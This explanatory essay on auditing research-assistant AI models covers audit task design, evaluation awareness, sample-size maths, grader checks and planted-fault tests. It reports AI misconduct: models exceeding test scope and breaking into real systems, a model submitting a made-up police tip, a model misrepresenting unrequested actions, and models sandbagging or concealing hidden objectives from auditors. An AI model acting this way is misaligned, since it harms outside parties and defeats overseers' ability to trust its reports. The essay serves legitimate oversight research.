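Copies of one model can share a fault in a way that people in different laboratories usually don't. Suppose an author misstates 10% of results and a reviewer misses 10% of the misstatements. If their errors are independent, 1% of results are wrong and get through. If the reviewer is a copy of the author with the same blind spot, as many as 10% could. Human fraud is also usually limited to the work of one person or group, while a fault in a widely used model could affect thousands of projects in the same week. This uniformity also makes auditing worthwhile, because a fault that auditors find in one copy probably exists in the others,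 and the developer can correct them all.

### When a passed audit misleads

The most serious objection is that an audit could make matters worse, because a company that trusts a misleading pass may give the model more freedom than it would have given an unaudited one. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training improved its behaviour or taught it to pass. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, a limitation that Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report.

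A simple calculation shows when this happens. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious fault, and an audit would catch 60% of faulty models without ever failing a good one. After a pass, the chance of a fault is

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4.3%

If the audit catches only 10% of faulty models, a pass lowers the chance that the model is faulty from 10% to 9.1%. Suppose the developer responds to the pass by doubling the model's unsupervised work, and that this alone would double the expected harm. Overall, the expected harm still falls by about 15% with the better audit, but rises by about 82% with the worse one.

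Developers rarely know whether their audit is thorough. Anthropic's first search for security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. When the company assembled the records for METR, it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which included a fourth case.

The objection is therefore a sound argument against supervising a model less because it passed an audit, unless separate evidence shows how many faults the audit would catch, but it is a much weaker argument against using audits to find faults. If auditors catch a model inventing results in a realistic test, the developer has learned something important even if the audit missed ten other problems. One way to estimate how many faults an audit misses is to plant some in a model and see how many the auditors find without being told about them.

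## Auditing the behaviour of a model that does research

Auditors first list the conduct they are looking for. For a model that does research, the main concerns are that it might invent data, hide failed runs, present an old idea as new, exceed its permissions or make less effort on some tasks than on others. They build tasks that could bring out each fault, run them many times and compare the model's reports with its logs. They then check their graders against human judgements, compare the results with records of real use and state what the audit could have missed.

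### Turning a concern into a task

"Dishonesty" is too broad a label for different graders to apply consistently, so an audit needs to name specific acts. In case studies of misaligned agents, Anthropic gives examples of conduct that developers can measure, such as altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic named altering the results of AI safety research as a way a model could make serious harm more likely later.

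| Conduct | A task that could bring it out | Evidence in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing data | An instrument's file stops halfway through the experiment | The report contains values that no file contains |
| Hiding failed runs | The data show no effect, but the sponsor expects one | The model ran more analyses than it reported |
| Overstating novelty | A literature search finds a paper with the same idea | The model opened the paper but didn't mention it |
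| Exceeding permission | The missing data are in a folder that the instructions rule out | The model tried to open the folder |
| Uneven effort | Two tasks are equally hard, but only one concerns flaws in the model's own safety training | The model made fewer checks in one task |

To find out whether a model hides failed runs, an auditor could generate data on 400 plants in which a fertiliser has no effect on growth. The auditor would then ask the model to analyse the data for a company that has already announced the product. An honest model would report that the fertiliser made no measurable difference. But the model might divide the plants by soil, age or height until one group shows a significant effect. If it tests ten groups independently at the usual 5% level, it has a 40% chance of at least one false positive. The auditor could check the log to see how many groups the model tried.

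The auditor should run the same task without the sponsor, and again with data in which the fertiliser works. A model that leaves out analyses equally often in every version probably has a careless habit. If it does so mainly when the sponsor wants an effect that isn't there, pressure from the sponsor is the more likely cause.

Coding audits already use a similar design. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) describes tasks in which an agent has to fix a program but one of the tests is impossible to pass. The instructions forbid changing the tests, so an honest agent has to report that it can't finish.

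Limits on what the model may do also need to be explicit. In the security tests that led Claude models to break into real systems, Anthropic found that none of the instructions specified which systems were in scope. The models' actions were still harmful, but unclear limits make it harder to tell a misunderstanding from a deliberate breach.

Uneven effort is the hardest of these faults to detect, because a deliberately weak answer can look like a lack of ability. In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested ten ways of detecting it in an auditing game. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditors could not identify the underperforming models by questioning alone. Comparing performance on matched tasks may reveal a suspicious difference, but auditors would still have to rule out that one task was harder for the model.

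### How an auditor model works

Writing thousands of tests and reading every transcript would take human auditors too long, so they give much of this work to other models. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for this purpose, in October 2025. In Petri, an auditor model creates a situation for the model under test, called the target, and a judge model grades the transcript.

A person first writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to test. The auditor turns this into instructions for the target, plays the user and creates simulated tools. When the target calls a tool, the auditor writes the output. Anthropic also lets the auditor return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. In the fertiliser task, for example, the auditor could play a manager who asks for a more positive summary, then go back and make the same request before the analysis. The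 judge then scores the transcript from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version of Petri with 181 seeds. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each used every seed once, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges from different companies then scored every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results among the models available at the time. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It often took actions that nobody had requested and misrepresented them when questioned. This behaviour would be serious in a laboratory, because people reading the report might not know that the experiment had changed.

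The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. A set of seeds with more opportunities for deception will produce a higher average deception score, even if the model is the same.

Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI, so that no AI developer controls the tool. In its announcement of the third version, Anthropic says that UK AISI made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research. These tests are close to what an audit of a research model needs, though sabotage is only one way research can go wrong.

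Petri covers many behaviours briefly. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 built-in seeds, and users can also write their own. To test one behaviour in depth, they can give a general description of it, such as "sycophancy", to Bloom, a companion tool that generates the scenarios and the grading criteria (Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* explains the steps).

Simulated tools are a weakness in audits of research tasks because an auditor that makes up an instrument's readings may contradict itself, and a capable target could notice. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that reduces this problem by running the target inside a real coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, with the agent's usual instructions and tools. The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The auditor has less control, but the target's behaviour should be closer to its behaviour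 in real use.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can lead an audit to underestimate the risk. Some models write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, but a model can also act on that suspicion without writing it down.

To make Petri's tests more realistic, Anthropic rewrote the seeds with more background detail and added a classifier that flags implausible messages for the auditor to revise before the target sees them. On Claude models, the median reduction in stated evaluation awareness was 21.7% with the rewritten seeds, 37.2% with the classifier and 47.3% with both. These are relative reductions, so a 47.3% reduction would lower a rate of 40% of transcripts to about 21%. Anthropic has no firm evidence of how much unstated awareness fell.

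A test can look artificial because of avoidable details, such as inconsistent tool output, or because the situation itself is unusual. Improving the details does little to fix the second problem. The changes in Petri also made some opportunities for misconduct so subtle that the target model missed them. A research audit should therefore record whether the model noticed the opportunity. If it never opened the folder that lists the failed runs, auditors can infer little from its report about whether it would hide them.

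Kissane and colleagues measured realism without relying on what the target wrote. They showed a judge model one audit transcript and one transcript of real use and asked it to pick out the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs the judge got wrong, so 50% would mean the judge did no better than chance. With the standard version of Petri, the rate was 4.6% across 50 audits that contained an impossible test. When the auditor could use real code, system prompts and tool definitions, the rate rose to 32.8%.

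Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits. That is mildly reassuring, but the judge could still identify most of the audits, so the result doesn't show how the model would behave if it had no reason to suspect a test. The real transcripts also came mostly from one researcher's use of Claude Code. In a different test, in which the target learned that it would soon be shut down, rewriting the scenario raised the win rate from near zero to 15.0%, and real materials then raised it only to 19.3%.

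Models also mistake real use for a test. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real conversations as evaluations, particularly strange or harmful ones. This can be dangerous if a model is less careful when it thinks nothing is real. In the security incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet.

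At first, Anthropic took such statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It changed its view after further tests. Some of these used resampling, in which researchers edit the evidence in a transcript and restart the model from a chosen point. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task.

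Auditors can also use resampling on research tasks. Suppose a model leaves out a failed run and writes that the instrument was broken. Auditors can restart the model from just before that decision, with a record showing that the instrument worked. If the model leaves out the run again and gives a different reason, the broken instrument was probably not why it left out the run the first time.

### How many runs are enough

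Suppose a model invents data in 1 of every 1,000 runs. If p is the chance of a fault in one run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one fault in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For 1,000 runs, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, so more than a third of audits of this size would find nothing. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, the auditor needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

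or about 3,000 runs. If laboratories then use the model for 100,000 runs, it will invent data in about 100 of them.

An audit that finds no fault in n runs rules out, with 95% confidence, only fault rates above about 3/n. A clean result in 1,000 runs is therefore compatible with a fault rate of 0.3%, or 300 cases in 100,000 runs. Petri's 362 transcripts per model would have only a 30% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in 1 of 1,000 runs, even if every seed could provoke it. Having three judges score each transcript doesn't change this, because the target still ran only 362 times.

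Serious faults can be much rarer. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's July report that six of 141,006 evaluation runs, or about 1 in 23,500, involved unauthorised access to real systems. An audit of 1,000 similar runs would have had a 4% chance of including a case, and it would have needed about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance. These figures are approximate because the first search for such cases missed one.

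The same kind of fault can be common in other conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a UK AISI security test in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that normally come with Anthropic's general-release models were off. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 90% chance of revealing the problem at least once.

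Testing the right situation can therefore be far quicker than adding runs. Suppose a model hides a failed experiment only when a sponsor objects to the result, and then in one of five runs. If this situation arises in 1 of 200 projects, the overall rate is 1 in 1,000. An auditor who samples ordinary projects needs about 3,000 runs to be reasonably sure of seeing the behaviour. One who tests with an objecting sponsor needs only 14, but has to think of that situation in advance, which is difficult.

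Running one task 1,000 times is also less informative than running 1,000 different tasks. If an audit runs each task m times, its effective number of runs is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how similar the results are within a task, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten tasks, 100 runs of each and a ρ of 0.1, the 1,000 runs carry about as much information as 92 independent ones.

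Auditors need to repeat some runs, because a single good run may be luck. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real. When the researchers resampled the transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs.

### Grading transcripts and checking the graders

The grader needs the execution log as well as the conversation. It can first list what happened, including every dataset the model opened and every analysis it ran, then read the report and mark where it differs from the list. This order matters because a plausible explanation can influence the grader. Anthropic found that biased reasoning in a model's transcript can mislead a monitor that reads it.

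Before auditors rely on a model to grade thousands of transcripts, several people should grade a sample separately. Simple agreement can be misleading when misconduct is rare. If two people each mark 5% of transcripts as dishonest at random, they will still agree on 90.5% of them, because they both mark most transcripts as honest. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

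If the two people actually agree on 92% of transcripts, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.16. A value this low suggests that the definition of misconduct is too vague, and the auditors should revise it before they test a model against the people's grades.

The next step is to measure how often the grader misses misconduct and how often it raises a false alarm. A random sample may contain no misconduct at all, so auditors can add known cases, for example by deleting a failed run from an honest report. Suppose the grader catches 80% of these cases and wrongly flags 3% of honest transcripts. If it flags 5% of the transcripts in an audit, the true rate is about

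(0.05 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) ≈ 2.6%

In 1,000 transcripts, the grader would raise 50 flags, of which about 21 would be correct, and it would miss another five cases. For a fault that occurs in 1 of 1,000 runs, the same grader would raise about 30 false alarms for each real case. People therefore have to read the flagged transcripts before reporting a rate.

Adding more copies of the same grader may not help, because they share its blind spots. If three graders each miss 20% of cases independently, only 0.8% of cases will get past all three, but three copies of one grader could all miss the same 20%, even if they have different names and roles. Copies of the target model are especially poor judges, since they may accept the same excuses as the target does.

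Copies of a model can still catch errors caused by the context of a particular run. Anthropic gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual tool outputs from the security incident, without the earlier transcript. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that the outputs came from a real system. Using a fresh copy is an easy way to check whether a long chain of reasoning has led a model to a wrong conclusion, but it can't replace review by a different model or a person.

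Models from different companies are more independent, though they may have learned from similar text. In Kissane and colleagues' study, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to mistake strange or harmful conversations for tests, so the two models do not share all their biases. Auditors can measure the overlap by giving every judge the same known cases and counting the ones they all miss.

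### What records of real use add

Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal the behaviour in the security incidents. The company had never tested its models on an exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. It has since added such a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so it is unclear how they would behave on the real internet.

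Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes less severe cases, in which Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says that the cases had minimal real-world effect and that it notified each agency.

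Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form to the Philadelphia police with a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. The model was doing a task that involved inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Unlike the security tests, this task did not ask the model to attack anything. A research agent that collects data from public websites could face similar choices, because it has to decide which forms and databases it may use.

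*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most of the cases came from a transcript review that began in July. Anthropic's own report doesn't give the number of incidents found or transcripts searched. The cases show that this conduct occurs, but without those numbers nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how often.

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. Rijo reports that the tools blocked every case in the company's account. This is a necessary first test, but the company already knew about those cases, and a new kind of action might still get through.

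Suspending web access protects other people's websites, but it also makes the tests less like real work, because a research agent often needs to search the web. Auditors could instead use saved copies of websites, with forms that appear to work but send nothing to anyone. A model may notice that the pages are out of date and suspect a test, so a safe test will probably involve some evaluation awareness.

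Auditors learn most by comparing how often a model does the same thing in tests and in real use. If it leaves failed runs out of its reports in 2% of test projects but 6% of comparable real ones, the tests don't reproduce whatever causes the difference. Users' projects may contain private data, so a laboratory might first compare only counts, such as the number of analyses in each log and in the matching report, and ask users' permission before anyone reads further.

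An outsider can also use real records to check the developer's account. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four security incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### Planting faults to test the auditors

Records of real use reveal faults that an audit missed only if somebody notices them. Researchers can measure misses more directly by training a known fault into a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In an early blind test, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking as a hidden objective and to conceal this from auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams found the objective.

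This was a good result, but with only four teams the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. A team also can't repeat the test once it knows the answer. AuditBench uses an AI agent as the auditor, which can repeat the test because each run starts with no memory of earlier ones.

AuditBench contains 56 models with 14 planted behaviours. Two of the behaviours are relevant to research: inventing citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety, and writing a program that appears to solve a problem only because it contains the expected test answers. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to admit to their planted behaviours.

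The auditing agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a helper model to write many different openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

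The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. It averaged 51.3% across the tools for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tested an auditing method only on the easiest models would greatly overestimate how well it works on harder ones.

The agent's success rate fell to 30.9% when it could also read Petri transcripts made with the default seeds. Those seeds mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage, and the agent spent much of its time following up ideas from them. However, it found one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 17 without them. Seeds about research would probably be more useful than a general collection for auditing a research model.

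Finding a clue is also easier than interpreting it. When an agent audited the model that cheated on programming problems, a tool that reads the model's internal activity pointed to programming competition formats. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and failed to identify the cheating. An auditor with a list of specific kinds of research misconduct might have tested for cheating directly.

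These success rates don't translate directly into the chance of finding a natural fault. Giving the agent ten guesses makes the test easier than a real audit, where no answer key shows which guess is right. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model and had a limited budget for each investigation, so current auditors might do considerably better. A developer can test its usual audit by planting research faults in a copy of its own model and running the audit on that copy.

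### Stating what the audit did not rule out

An audit report should give the number of runs, tasks and faults, the grader's error rates and the exact version of the model. It should also list the tools and permissions the model had, because results obtained without internet access may not hold once a laboratory connects the model to the web, and a model that is safe when it analyses a spreadsheet may behave differently when it controls a robot.

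A useful audit statement might read: "In 3,000 runs of 300 research tasks, we found no invented data. Our grader caught 80% of planted cases. We did not test projects longer than a day or tasks with live internet access." If the runs were independent and the grader perfect, finding no invented data would rule out rates of invention above about 0.1%. Because the grader catches only 80% of cases, the limit rises to about 0.125% (0.1% / 0.8). Runs of the same task are not fully independent, which raises the limit further.

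Withholding a score is sometimes the honest choice. Anthropic chose not to report full results from one set of extreme scenarios in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the document that describes its tests of the model, which Willison quotes. The model had often recognised the scenarios as tests. Anthropic expected that it had also recognised them in cases where it didn't say so, and did not trust the results to represent real behaviour.

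An audit before release is only one form of oversight. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, places it alongside monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. The institute's separate December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. A laboratory should therefore save complete logs even after a clean audit, and repeat the audit whenever the model, its tools or its permissions change.
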